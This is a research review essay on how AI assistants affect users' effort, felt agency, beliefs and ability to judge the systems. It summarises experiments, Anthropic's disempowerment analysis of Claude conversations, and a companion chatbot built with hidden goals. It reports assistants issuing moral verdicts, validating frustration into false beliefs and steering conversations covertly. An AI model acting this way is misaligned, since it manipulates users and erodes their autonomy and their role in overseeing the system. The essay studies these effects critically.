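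The result counts only slightly against the hypothesis, because a standard for effort can fall only if people get used to less effort, and people with the assistant found the practice about as demanding as people without it did. Maier and colleagues instructed their assistant to give guidance by default and the full answer only on request. Fewer than 40% of participants in this group ever requested an answer, and averaged over the whole group, participants did so on 18% of problems, but in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% used the AI mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues tested whether access to a fairly restrained assistant makes later work feel harder, and found no good evidence that it does. Whether a long run of instant answers would have this effect is still unknown.

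One group that had AI reported significantly more effort on the test than people without AI, by 0.53 points (p = 0.023). During practice, people in this group earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the answer. Easy answers are unlikely to have caused the difference by lowering their standard for effort, because this group used the assistant less than the group with ordinary access. Earning points for doing their own work may have made people try harder.

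The study also bears on the second mechanism. Before the test, participants predicted how many of the six problems they would solve. On average, they underestimated themselves, with those who had practised alone solving 0.93 more than they predicted and those who had practised with the assistant solving 0.53 more. The differences among the five groups were not significant, so a short practice with AI did not noticeably worsen people's judgement of their own ability. However, these participants had seen the correct solution after every problem, so even those who used the assistant could compare their work with it. People may also overestimate themselves. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did not recognise that they then did worse without it.

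### Showing people what they hand over

Maier and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce requests for answers without restricting the assistant, and one of their two methods worked. After each practice problem, some participants read a short note written by a language model. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and pointed out something about their own understanding that only they could judge. A bar above a four-step scale showed how much of the work the assistant had done. The note-writing model had instructions not to give advice or praise, because participants might otherwise use AI less just to please the researchers.

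The share of problems on which people asked for full answers was about 5 percentage points lower among those who received these notes. About as many people asked for at least one answer with the notes as without them, but they were less likely to keep asking. After asking for one answer, participants asked for the next one too 70% of the time without the notes and 56% of the time with them.

They also solved about 5 percentage points more of the test problems. That result is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 11 points, though it passed the study's planned statistical test, which checked only for an improvement. People who had read the notes were no better at predicting their scores, and the test felt about as hard to them as to the others. The notes seem to have changed what people did during practice, but there is no sign that they changed anyone's standard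 for effort.

### Less effort, but not less time

Liu and colleagues describe the standard in terms of time, but a task can feel easier without taking less time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people small tasks such as finding a spelling error or naming an Olympic medallist. Some worked alone and others used GPT-4o, now an old model. Other participants predicted how long the tasks would take. Their predictions were about right for people working alone, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. Overall, the AI saved no time, but it made the tasks feel easier by 0.61 points on a seven-point effort scale.

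*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of three experiments by the same team. These had similar results and also compared the effort people predicted with the effort they reported.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone, in seconds | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Time with AI, in seconds | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Effort alone (1–7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1–7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

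People expected the AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier tasks, they took 10 seconds longer with the AI. They spent much of the time writing the request, so an assistant that already has access to the task, like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments, should be quicker.

These results complicate the idea that AI changes people's standard for how long a task should take. If a small task takes about as long with AI as without it, people cannot get used to it taking less time. They get used to less effort instead, or to an impression of speed. In the smaller study, Yu and colleagues suggest that a task does not feel long with AI help but does once the help is gone. The study did not test this conjecture, which is close to Liu and colleagues' hypothesis.

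People expected small tasks to take more effort without AI than they actually took (2.66 against 2.36). This does not show that using AI made people dread small tasks more than they should, although it seems to be better support for that idea. The researchers had not randomly assigned the people who made these predictions to use AI beforehand, and people may have dreaded small tasks long before chatbots existed. In the smaller study, frequent AI users also did not overestimate its time savings by more than other people did, although one might expect them to if regular use distorted their judgement.

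People's accurate predictions of how long a task takes without help are also consistent with the hypothesis. The woman can know that a letter takes 20 minutes to write and still feel that this is too long.

The third experiment in Yu and colleagues' larger set comes closest to testing the whole loop. The researchers randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had worked alone did not use it significantly less than people who had filled in the questionnaire, so the gap seems to come from AI use encouraging more AI use.

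This supports the last step of the loop, in which offloading leads to more offloading, but not the step before it. Afterwards, participants who had started with AI were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The groups did not differ significantly on whether working alone required more mental effort than using AI (p = 0.28). Two tasks may be too few to change how effort feels, but people can evidently come to rely on AI more without any detectable change in how hard they think working alone is. Yu and colleagues mention inertia, the tendency to carry on as one began, as a possible reason. Those who had started with AI had also just learned how the chat panel worked.

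### Other reasons to skip a problem

Several ordinary explanations could account for Liu and colleagues' results without a change in anyone's standards.

The most obvious explanation is that the AI group had less practice. The control group worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many people in the AI group copied answers. In Experiment 2, the AI group also made slightly more mistakes on the problems they attempted, getting about 79% right compared with 83% in the control group. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem, which should have helped anyone who had already worked it out. People with less practice will find a problem harder and may skip it for that reason alone. This explanation works less well for reading comprehension, because adults have read all their lives and five practice questions seem too few to explain a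 gap of 13 percentage points.

Annoyance at losing the assistant is harder to rule out. Participants knew that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but it disappeared without warning. In Experiments 2 and 3, the researchers gave the control group a side panel and removed it at the same point. That panel held only solutions they had already seen or general reading tips, so few people are likely to have minded losing it. In a sense, annoyance also depends on a reference point, because participants have come to treat having help as normal. But they are reacting to the missing assistant, and their view of how much work a fraction problem should take may not have changed.

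Low stakes alone cannot explain the difference, since neither group had anything to gain from a correct answer, but they could magnify it. Skipping is the fastest way for people on a fixed fee to finish, so a slight reluctance may be enough to make them skip. The same reluctance might not stop the woman from writing a letter that could save her tenancy. The effect outside the laboratory could therefore be much smaller for tasks that matter to people, though perhaps no smaller for the many tasks that don't.

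The two groups in Experiment 2 also received different instructions. The control group was told to use pen and paper and take their time, while the AI group was told to use the AI. When the AI was removed, some people in that group may not have had paper at hand.

### An experiment that could separate them

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to change what people are used to without also changing how much they have practised. They could begin by having everyone practise fractions alone until they reached the same level. They would then randomly assign participants to three groups, which would each spend 20 minutes on an unrelated task, such as word puzzles. One group would solve the puzzles alone. Another would get each answer from an assistant immediately. The third would get the same answers after about as long as a typical person takes to solve the puzzle.

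The assistant would then be unavailable, and everyone would solve 15 new fraction problems under identical instructions. Half of each group would earn money for every correct answer. Half would solve the problems immediately and the other half the next day, when any annoyance should have passed.

Before the fraction problems, all participants would also watch the same recording of a stranger working through a problem in 40 seconds and judge how slow and how laborious it looked. Their own skill should matter little to this judgement, and they have nothing to gain or lose from it, so it comes closer to measuring their standards than their decisions to skip problems do. The explanations predict different results.

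| Explanation | Fraction problems skipped | Judgement of the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter standard for time | More after instant answers than after delayed ones | Looks slow after instant answers |
| Lower standard for effort | More after either kind of answer | Looks laborious after either kind |
| Less practice at fractions | Same in all groups | Same in all groups |
| Annoyance | More after either kind, but only on the same day | Same in all groups |
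| Low stakes | Any gap shrinks when correct answers earn money | Unaffected by the money |

The design assumes that a standard formed on word puzzles carries over to fractions. If standards are specific to one kind of task, all three groups would show similar results even if the hypothesis were true. A second version could use fractions throughout and compare only instant with delayed answers, but people in the delayed group might work on the problem while they wait and so get more practice.

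Fifteen unaided problems would also show whether the effect wears off. A shifted standard would recover almost completely by the fifteenth problem if a = 0.2, but nearly half of the shift would remain if a = 0.05.

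## Agency and the sense of deciding for oneself

One morning when her AI assistant was down, a woman had to decide for herself whether to send a letter, and she felt oddly exposed making the decision. That feeling is poor evidence of how much she runs her own life. A person's felt agency, her sense of deciding for herself, can differ from her actual control over outcomes, and she can have plenty of both without acting on her own values.

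Suppose the letter is about a broken boiler, and her landlord is an elderly man who lives downstairs. She wants hot water, but she cares more about staying on good terms with him. Without the assistant, she would hesitate for two days and then knock on his door. The assistant tells her that she is in the right and drafts a formal letter with a deadline and a legal threat. She changes two words, sends it, and feels more decisive than she has in months. A plumber comes on Thursday. Her felt agency has risen, and so has her control over the outcome. But the letter did not reflect what she cares about most, so she acted less from her own values than if she had hesitated and then knocked. On another day, without the assistant, she could feel unsure of herself while doing exactly what she believes in.

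*AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gains in what people can do with AI (outcome control) from control over the experience of using it (process control). It also contrasts people's long-term aspirations with immediate desires that they often regret. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally, make choices and influence outcomes. It treats autonomy, which includes acting in line with one's values, as a related concept and does not examine it. A study could therefore report that the woman's agency increased without detecting what she lost.

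### Searching conversations for lost agency

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of loss in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. It illustrates each part of this definition with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

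- **Beliefs.** An assistant leads him to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgements.** He knows what the forest is, but the conversation presses him into ranking economic needs above it, which is not how he would rank them himself.
- **Actions.** He knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but he is short of time, and the public comment that the assistant drafts for him does not express his position.

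The definition concerns what happens to a person, regardless of which skills they keep or lose. The man with the public comment counts as less empowered even though he could still have written a better one himself, while a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars and uses satellite navigation is no less empowered.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a user valued, so they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the chance that a conversation of this kind could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. For example, a rating was severe for beliefs if the assistant confirmed a delusion, for value judgements if the user systematically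 handed over moral judgement to the assistant, and for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also checked the text for signs that the distortion had occurred.

The table combines rates from Anthropic's summary of the study with the paper's own figures for those signs.

| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
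|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test. On a four-level scale, random ratings would pass it 62.5% of the time if the true levels were evenly spread. Rates for rare categories are also sensitive to small errors. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations as a severe distortion of beliefs, these errors alone would exceed the rate in the table.

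The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even if the estimates were well off. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type (Anthropic's chart puts the figure nearer 9.5%), as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. An average across all use therefore understates how often the problem arises when people ask about a partner or parent.

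In those personal conversations, the assistant typically gave a verdict or a script because the user asked for one. People asked whether they were in the wrong, what to reply and when to send it, and often came back for more instructions. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their agency while Claude obliged. That description seems right for many single exchanges, but it doesn't settle whether earlier exchanges had made asking feel normal.

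### A rising trend among rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied change over time by sampling 563,612 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model would more likely cause a sudden jump. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within the high-risk topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant.

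The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential may also have risen because the mix of rated conversations changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about faulty code. If a better model eliminates 300 of those complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%, even though users neither asked for nor received more verdicts. The trend is based on a new sample of conversations each month and does not track individual users, so it cannot show that anyone became more deferential.

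### Potential, harm and sensible deference

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands her illness, so every consultation could distort her beliefs or push her into treatment she would not want, though whether it does depends on the doctor. Similarly, a user who asks an AI system "what should I do?" may get the answer she would have reached on her own. But a harmful conversation may end without any sign of harm, because the harm comes later or the user never returns to mention it.

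Deference is often reasonable. The woman has good reason to trust a reliable source on how much notice a landlord must give, because knowing the law helps her do what she wants. She can also sensibly hand over a choice that matters little to her and save her attention for one that matters more. The researchers acknowledge that in an acute crisis, getting someone to safety should come before helping them clarify their values.

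The case for deferring to an assistant is weaker when the answer depends on what she cares about. The assistant can be better informed about tenancy law than she is, but only she can tell it how much she values a neighbour's goodwill, and in the boiler case it didn't ask her.

The study's rating scale is based on the researchers' disputable view that each person must discover her values for herself. An assistant gets a rating of "none" for value judgements only if it helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. But friends often give each other blunt moral verdicts, and someone may ask for one in order to have something to argue with. A reader who thinks frank advice usually helps people find out what they value will regard some of the flagged conversations as good ones.

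### What users approved of

In the same feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated interactions. The table compares this rate with the rate for flagged conversations.

| Type of distortion | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above the overall rate | Above the overall rate |
| Value judgements | Above the overall rate | Well below it |
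| Actions | Above the overall rate | Well below it |

Users tended to give favourable ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement, but stopped doing so when acting on the AI's advice or adopting its values had turned out badly. Users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving favourable ratings, presumably because they did not think the beliefs were false. Developers can use such ratings in training, so the ratings may also affect other users.

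The drop in the right-hand column is partly a result of the method. The classification guide counted a conversation as an actual distortion of action only if there was evidence that the user had acted because of the AI and then regretted it, resented it or recognised that it did not reflect their own judgement. People who regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. The guide for beliefs used different criteria, and most of the people identified under it said they still believed.

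The ratings are also weak evidence that users prefer to have their judgement taken over. A rating covers the whole conversation up to that point, so a user who gives a positive one may be grateful for an hour of patience rather than for the assistant's verdict on her husband. Users also didn't rate alternative replies, so one who approved of a ready-made script might have approved just as much of a reply that asked what she wanted to say. Only a minority of users choose to give ratings, and they have probably had more very good and very bad experiences than most users.

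Timing could also explain some of the gap. Approval of all conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while flagged conversations became more common. If every kind of conversation had 75% approval in the first half of the period and 83% in the second, users would have no preference for flagged conversations. But if flagged conversations were twice as common in the second half, they would still average 80.3% approval, compared with 79% overall. The published comparison uses a single baseline for the whole period. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations from the same month would remove this problem.

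Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training. They wrote 3,600 synthetic conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply, such as a direct verdict on a moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. As in Shapira and colleagues' test of agreement, the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of candidates. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the sets grew, so the model's scores neither favoured nor penalised such replies much.

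This is mildly reassuring, because a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reproduce the preference that the raw ratings suggest, although it did not correct the problem either. However, the prompts were artificial and extreme, and the grader was noisy. The grader sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". That phrase may well make a user feel more in charge, but it does not change how much she decided for herself.

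### Regret as a sign that a standard survived

Some users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and came back upset. In the study's paraphrase, they said "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had delegated an important action but still judged the message wrong by their own standard. If their idea of what they would say had shifted to match the assistant's, the message would have sounded to them like something they would say.

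Some of the regret may not have been about authenticity. Many of these messages led to a quarrel or to one person blocking the other, and someone who has just lost a relationship has reason to disown the text that ended it. If the same words had brought a reconciliation, the sender might have thought them well put. Users also complained within the same conversation, sometimes almost at once, so their complaints are weak evidence of what happens to a user's standards over a year of such messages.

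The method also finds only users who kept their own standards, because only they object. Someone who had fully adopted the assistant's way of judging her husband would express no regret, so the classifier would find nothing. This may be why the researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements in the December conversations, although 7,883 of them had moderate or severe potential for it. It is equally possible that such distortion rarely happens. We can't tell which explanation is right from transcripts alone, since a person who had changed her mind for good reasons would look the same.

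### People who feel more in control

Studies that ask users directly have more positive findings. A July 2026 ethnographic study looked at 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. They consistently associated sustained use with gains in their own agency, and these perceived gains often influenced how they used the chatbots more than concerns about accuracy or reliability did. The researchers caution that feeling more agency immediately may not lead to material benefits or greater long-term capacity.

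These users' reports deserve weight. Someone who has put off a complaint to her bank for a year and finally sends it has gained some control, and she has more evidence of that than a classifier gets from one transcript. A study of 51 people who chose to use chatbots daily will probably miss those who felt worse and stopped, but Anthropic's classifiers have the opposite bias because they are designed to detect problems. The woman with the boiler would fit both sets of results. She would truthfully tell an interviewer that the assistant had made her more able to act, and the classifiers might still flag her conversation because of the letter.

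Yun and colleagues studied how control shifts within conversations. For a month, 22 adults chatted with "Day", a companion chatbot the researchers had built, for about 75 hours in total over some 192 sessions. Day had goals and strategies that the participants did not know about at first. Sometimes it kept pressing one subject, which made some people feel pushed. At other times it said it was bored and changed the subject, which they experienced as Day deliberately taking over. Participants could deflect, joke, set limits or leave, and the researchers conclude that they and the chatbot together shaped who was in control, turn by turn.

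After the month, the researchers interviewed the participants and showed them Day's profile of them and its goal for each conversation. Some felt empowered, while others felt manipulated. The conversations were already over, so the second group's sense of having been in charge had depended partly on not knowing what Day was doing. Felt agency can evidently fall when a person learns something true about a past conversation, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of actual control.

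The study had 22 participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show how common either reaction is. Day was also an unusual companion, designed with motives that the researchers would reveal. An ordinary assistant has no script for changing the subject, but it has instructions and training that its users mostly do not see.

### From borrowed words to borrowed beliefs

A user who asks an AI assistant for help wording a message can also adopt a belief that the assistant suggests. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a woman asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with her partner. Help with phrasing is ordinary cognitive offloading, but the chatbot also validates her frustration and suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. She comes to believe that he does not respect her, starts an argument on that basis,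 and carries the belief into later decisions about the relationship.

They call this *belief offloading* and set three conditions for it. In *uptake*, the AI's output contributes causally to her adopting the belief. In *formation*, she reasons or acts on it, which strengthens it. In *integration*, it persists and guides her in other situations. The belief can then affect others connected to it, so that a forgotten birthday becomes further evidence of disrespect. (The paper first requires all three conditions and later allows that the first two may be enough.)

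Guingrich and colleagues contrast offloading with *belief delegation*, in which a person has the AI do the research but keeps the final say. For example, a person delegates if she asks for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then makes up her own mind, but offloads if she accepts a conclusion chiefly because the AI endorsed it. It is hard for her to tell which she has done, because offloading depends on where a belief came from, and she can offload a belief while feeling that she reached it independently.

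The paper is conceptual and reports no data on how often this happens. Its conditions also seem to fit much ordinary learning, as when a student takes a belief from a teacher, acts on it and keeps it for life. The proposed difference is that an AI generates or frames a claim the person would not have produced independently, whereas a human witness passes on a belief that someone already holds. But good teachers also frame things in ways their students would never have found. It may matter more whether the person could give up the belief if she met a reason to. If the woman with the inconsiderate partner can still listen to his account and revise her view, she is in much the same position as anyone who has taken advice.

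### What counts as one's own decision

Repeated delegation could also change the standard by which people judge whether they are deciding for themselves. The simple rule from the worked example illustrates this if the woman's own part in a decision is scored from 0 to 10, where 10 means that she gathers the reasons, weighs them and finds the words without help. Her reference point starts at 10. With the assistant, she mostly chooses between drafts, which scores 3. Ten such decisions lower her reference point to 3.75 if a = 0.2, but only to 7.19 if a = 0.05.

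Now she makes a decision in which her part is 5. At the start this would have registered as −5, a decision made largely by someone else. At the faster rate it registers as +1.25, so she feels more in charge than usual while doing half of what she used to do. At the slower rate it still registers as −2.19. A wholly unaided decision stands 6.25 points above what she is used to at the faster rate, which might be why it feels exposed. (These numbers are invented, and there is no estimate of how quickly such a standard moves, if it moves at all.)

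In response-shift terms, this would be recalibration, because the scale still means the same thing and only her idea of a normal amount has changed. Reconceptualisation would go further and change what "I decided" means to her, perhaps from having weighed the reasons to having read the draft and pressed send. In either case, she could answer "I make my own decisions" on every survey while her part in those decisions shrank.

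She could also feel exposed simply because the risk is real. If the assistant has caught two bad mistakes in her letters, sending one that nobody has checked is riskier. The severe cases of reliance in Sharma and colleagues' data, roughly 1 conversation in 2,500, include people who asked whether to shower or eat first. But a single conversation doesn't show what came before it, and someone may ask an assistant such things because an illness or a crisis has already made small decisions impossible.

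No study has yet measured what people count as their own decision both before and after a period of delegation. The ethnography's participants were already daily users, so it does not show how they judged this before they started. The Day study followed the same people for a month, but it concerned control over a conversation and did not test whether their idea of a decision had changed.

A fairly cheap way to test whether assistants change users' standards for agency would be to have users judge someone else's decision. Researchers would randomly assign half the participants to an assistant that gives verdicts and drafts, and half to one that asks what they want and then helps them write. Before and after some weeks of use, participants would read about a man who asks a chatbot whether to leave his job, receives a recommendation and a resignation letter, and sends the letter unchanged. They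 would rate how far the decision was his. If the first group's ratings rose relative to the second group's, their standard would have moved, because the man's story is the same each time. Researchers could then take that shift into account when interpreting participants' ratings of their own decisions.

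## Why altered standards weaken users as a check on the system

Like researchers, developers and regulators depend on users' judgements. Developers use them to choose between replies and between versions of a product, and regulators learn about some problems from complaints. These judgements are most useful as a check on a system when the system has not altered them. If an assistant changes what its users treat as normal, it also changes how they judge it, even when they are honest.

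Users can act as a check on the system in at least six ways. The simple rule from the worked example suggests that a change in their standards affects some of these more than others.

| What the user does | What she compares | Effect of a moved standard |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a reply | The reply with facts she knows | Small, unless checking has come to seem too much effort |
| Rates a reply | The reply with what she is used to | Direct |
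| Stops using the assistant | The assistant with the alternatives | Large if the alternatives now register as losses |
| Answers a wellbeing survey | Her life with what she thinks normal | Direct |
| Complains | What happened with what she finds acceptable | Large, since people seldom complain about what seems normal |
| Gives or refuses consent | The offer with doing without it | Refusing may now feel like a loss |

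Of the six, corrections of fact are the least affected by altered standards. If the woman knows when her lease ends, she can tell when the assistant gets the date wrong, no matter how used to the assistant she is.

A changed standard can make users stricter as well as more lenient. In the worked example, the woman's rising standard lowered her ratings of the assistant but made her less likely to leave it, so a developer who read only the ratings might have concluded that the replies had got worse. By contrast, someone whose standard for agency has fallen, and who treats ready-made verdicts as normal, has little reason to complain about them. Users already tend to give high ratings to conversations that could disempower them. In both cases, the user's judgement depends partly on their history with the product, but the developer reads it as a judgement of the product alone.

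### Reported change and true change

Suppose that what a person reports equals the true level of something minus her standard for it. If she reports twice, then

reported change = true change − change in the standard

Under Vanier and colleagues' more general definition, response shift occurs whenever change in what the questions are meant to measure does not fully explain the change in people's answers. The subtraction is a simple special case that assumes both changes are on the same scale.

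Whether a change in the woman's ratings is a true change depends on what the survey is meant to measure. If the aim is to measure how comforted she feels, adaptation is a true change and only recalibration is an error. If it is to measure how much comfort her friend offers, both adaptation and recalibration will mislead whoever reads the results.

Now take a survey that asks an assistant's users, on a scale from 0 to 10, how far they make their own decisions. Over six months, their real part in those decisions falls by 2 points, and their idea of a normal part falls by 1.5. The reported change is −2 − (−1.5), or −0.5, so a large loss looks like a slight one. If their standard had fallen by the full 2 points, the survey would have shown no change. (These numbers are invented.)

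Surveying more people does not help. Suppose that individual changes also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Users surveyed | Average reported change | 95% interval | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.5 | −0.89 to −0.11 | −2 |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | −0.54 to −0.46 | −2 |

Surveying more users averages out random errors but not an error they all share, so the result becomes more precise but is still wrong. If users' standards had shifted in different directions and the shifts had averaged zero, a large survey would still have got the average right. But a widely used assistant has the same training whoever is talking to it, so its users' standards are more likely to shift in the same direction than those of people who each rely on a different friend.

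A comparison group corrects for anything that affects users and non-users alike, such as the season, but not for a shift in standards that the assistant causes, because that shift occurs only among users. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* raises this concern about trials in which patients assess themselves. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial of antidepressants and psychotherapy with 155 patients. After treatment, the patients' changed standards made them overstate their remaining symptoms, so they had improved more than their answers suggested. The shift was greater among those who had psychotherapy, so a direct comparison of the answers would have underrated psychotherapy. Months of talking to an assistant about one's problems probably affect standards more as psychotherapy does than as antidepressants do. But the direction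 of the error is hard to predict, since a study of 320 depressed adolescents found a shift in the opposite direction.

### When users remain a good check

Small shifts in the standard make reports only slightly less accurate. In the survey above, a shift of 0.2 would have left a reported fall of 1.8, which is close enough for most purposes. A larger shift still leaves the direction of the report correct if the standard moves less than the thing people are judging.

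Speed also matters. Suppose users' part in their decisions suddenly drops by 2 points, and their standard then closes 5% of the remaining gap with each decision (a = 0.05, the rough rate suggested by Kirk and colleagues' trial).

| Decisions since the drop | Change in the standard | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 10 | −0.80 | −1.20 |
| 30 | −1.57 | −0.43 |
| 60 | −1.91 | −0.09 |

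Users would report almost all of the drop if a developer asked them immediately, but almost none of it after sixty decisions. A gradual decline is even harder to detect from users' reports. If users' part falls by d at each decision, the gap between their part and their standard settles at d/a. With a at 0.05, a fall of 0.01 per decision also adds up to 2 points over 200 decisions, but the reported change never exceeds 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. This result assumes that standards adapt completely. If they moved only halfway, users would report a fall of about 1.1 points.

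A fixed comparison also protects users' ability to check the system. When users rate two things side by side, they judge both by the same standard, so a change in that standard largely cancels out. A survey can do the same by including a comparison. *Self-Evaluated Expertise in experimental physics* (2025) describes a questionnaire in which students answer each item once for themselves and once for an expert. If their use of the scale changes over a term, both answers should move together and the difference between them should remain. The protection is partial, because the course may also change what students think an expert does.

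Finally, some users can draw on the judgement of people the assistant has not influenced. The woman may have a sister who reads her letters and says that they no longer sound like her. New users can also help, since their standards have not had time to shift. If they rate the same replies differently from people who have used the assistant for a year, the long-term users' standards may have shifted, but the difference could also arise because people who liked the assistant were more likely to keep using it.

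### Feeling better at spotting fakes

A user has to recognise that a reply is false before they can correct it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied a similar skill over four weeks.

The researchers recruited 105 people, of whom 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each participant judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the correct answer. They judged those items again, then judged new ones without help.

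Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points when participants used the chatbot. On the new items that followed, which they answered without it, they did 15.3 points worse in week 4 than in week 0. Unaided performance at the start of each session, when participants had not used the chatbot for two weeks, fell by only 6.8 points. This smaller fall could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, and weaker than the evidence that people did worse just after using the chatbot.

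Almost all of the decline came from fake items. A growing tendency to call everything real would explain this, but it should also have raised accuracy on real items, which stayed about the same. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependency or tiredness. Tiredness would have affected the first session too, so to explain the decline it must have grown over the month, perhaps as people got bored. The study had no group without AI to show whether people get worse at this task anyway, and it used only 49 items, so those in the last session may have been harder.

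24tv.ua's *Исследование MIT показало, что ChatGPT и Claude могут ослаблять критическое мышление*, a typical press account, reported the 15.3% decline without the second measure and said that about a quarter of participants believed they were improving while their results showed the opposite. These were the 18 people the researchers labelled "Progressive Learners" because their written answers moved from scepticism in week 0 to saying in week 4 that the AI had taught them something. The paper's main text gives no accuracy figures for these 18 people, so the claim that they got worse is based on the average for all 67. Their label is also less firm than it sounds, because the paper uses one participant, P48, as an example of both a "Growing Skeptic" and a "Dependency Developer", with the same quotation each time.

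The study shows why a developer should not rely on asking users whether a product has made them more discerning. Many of these participants would have said yes, although their unaided accuracy did not improve on either measure. They may have lowered their standard for what counts as being able to spot a fake, or they may have credited themselves with the chatbot's work. The study measured their accuracy but not the standards by which they judged themselves, so either explanation is possible.

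The study also did not test users as a check on the chatbot itself. The researchers had removed the six items that their system got wrong, so participants had good reason to agree with it more often as the weeks went on. The results don't show how many of them would have noticed a wrong answer in week 4.

### Two weeks without an assistant

When users rate an assistant while they are still using it, they compare it with what they are used to. Their ratings cannot reflect what they would be doing without it, because they are not doing it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took assistants away to find out what users would do without them.

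The study included 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Half abstained for 14 days and half for one day. The one-day abstention made it harder for the second group to guess that it was the comparison group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

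| Outcome over the two weeks | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | 0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) |

Mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably. Two weeks after the break ended, when participants could use AI as they liked, the longer-break group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

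The effect on loneliness is small. The researchers planned a sample that could detect an effect of 0.3, and studies that detect much smaller effects than they were designed for tend to overstate them, although surveying the same people repeatedly made this study more precise. Dropout was uneven, with about 14% of the longer-break group and 26% of the other group missing the final survey. The researchers also changed their planned analysis, but the original method, with a correction for dropout, gave similar estimates. Dolan (2026) notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the paper had not been peer reviewed as of December 2026. OpenAI partly funded the study through a research grant and, according to the researchers, had no role in the work.

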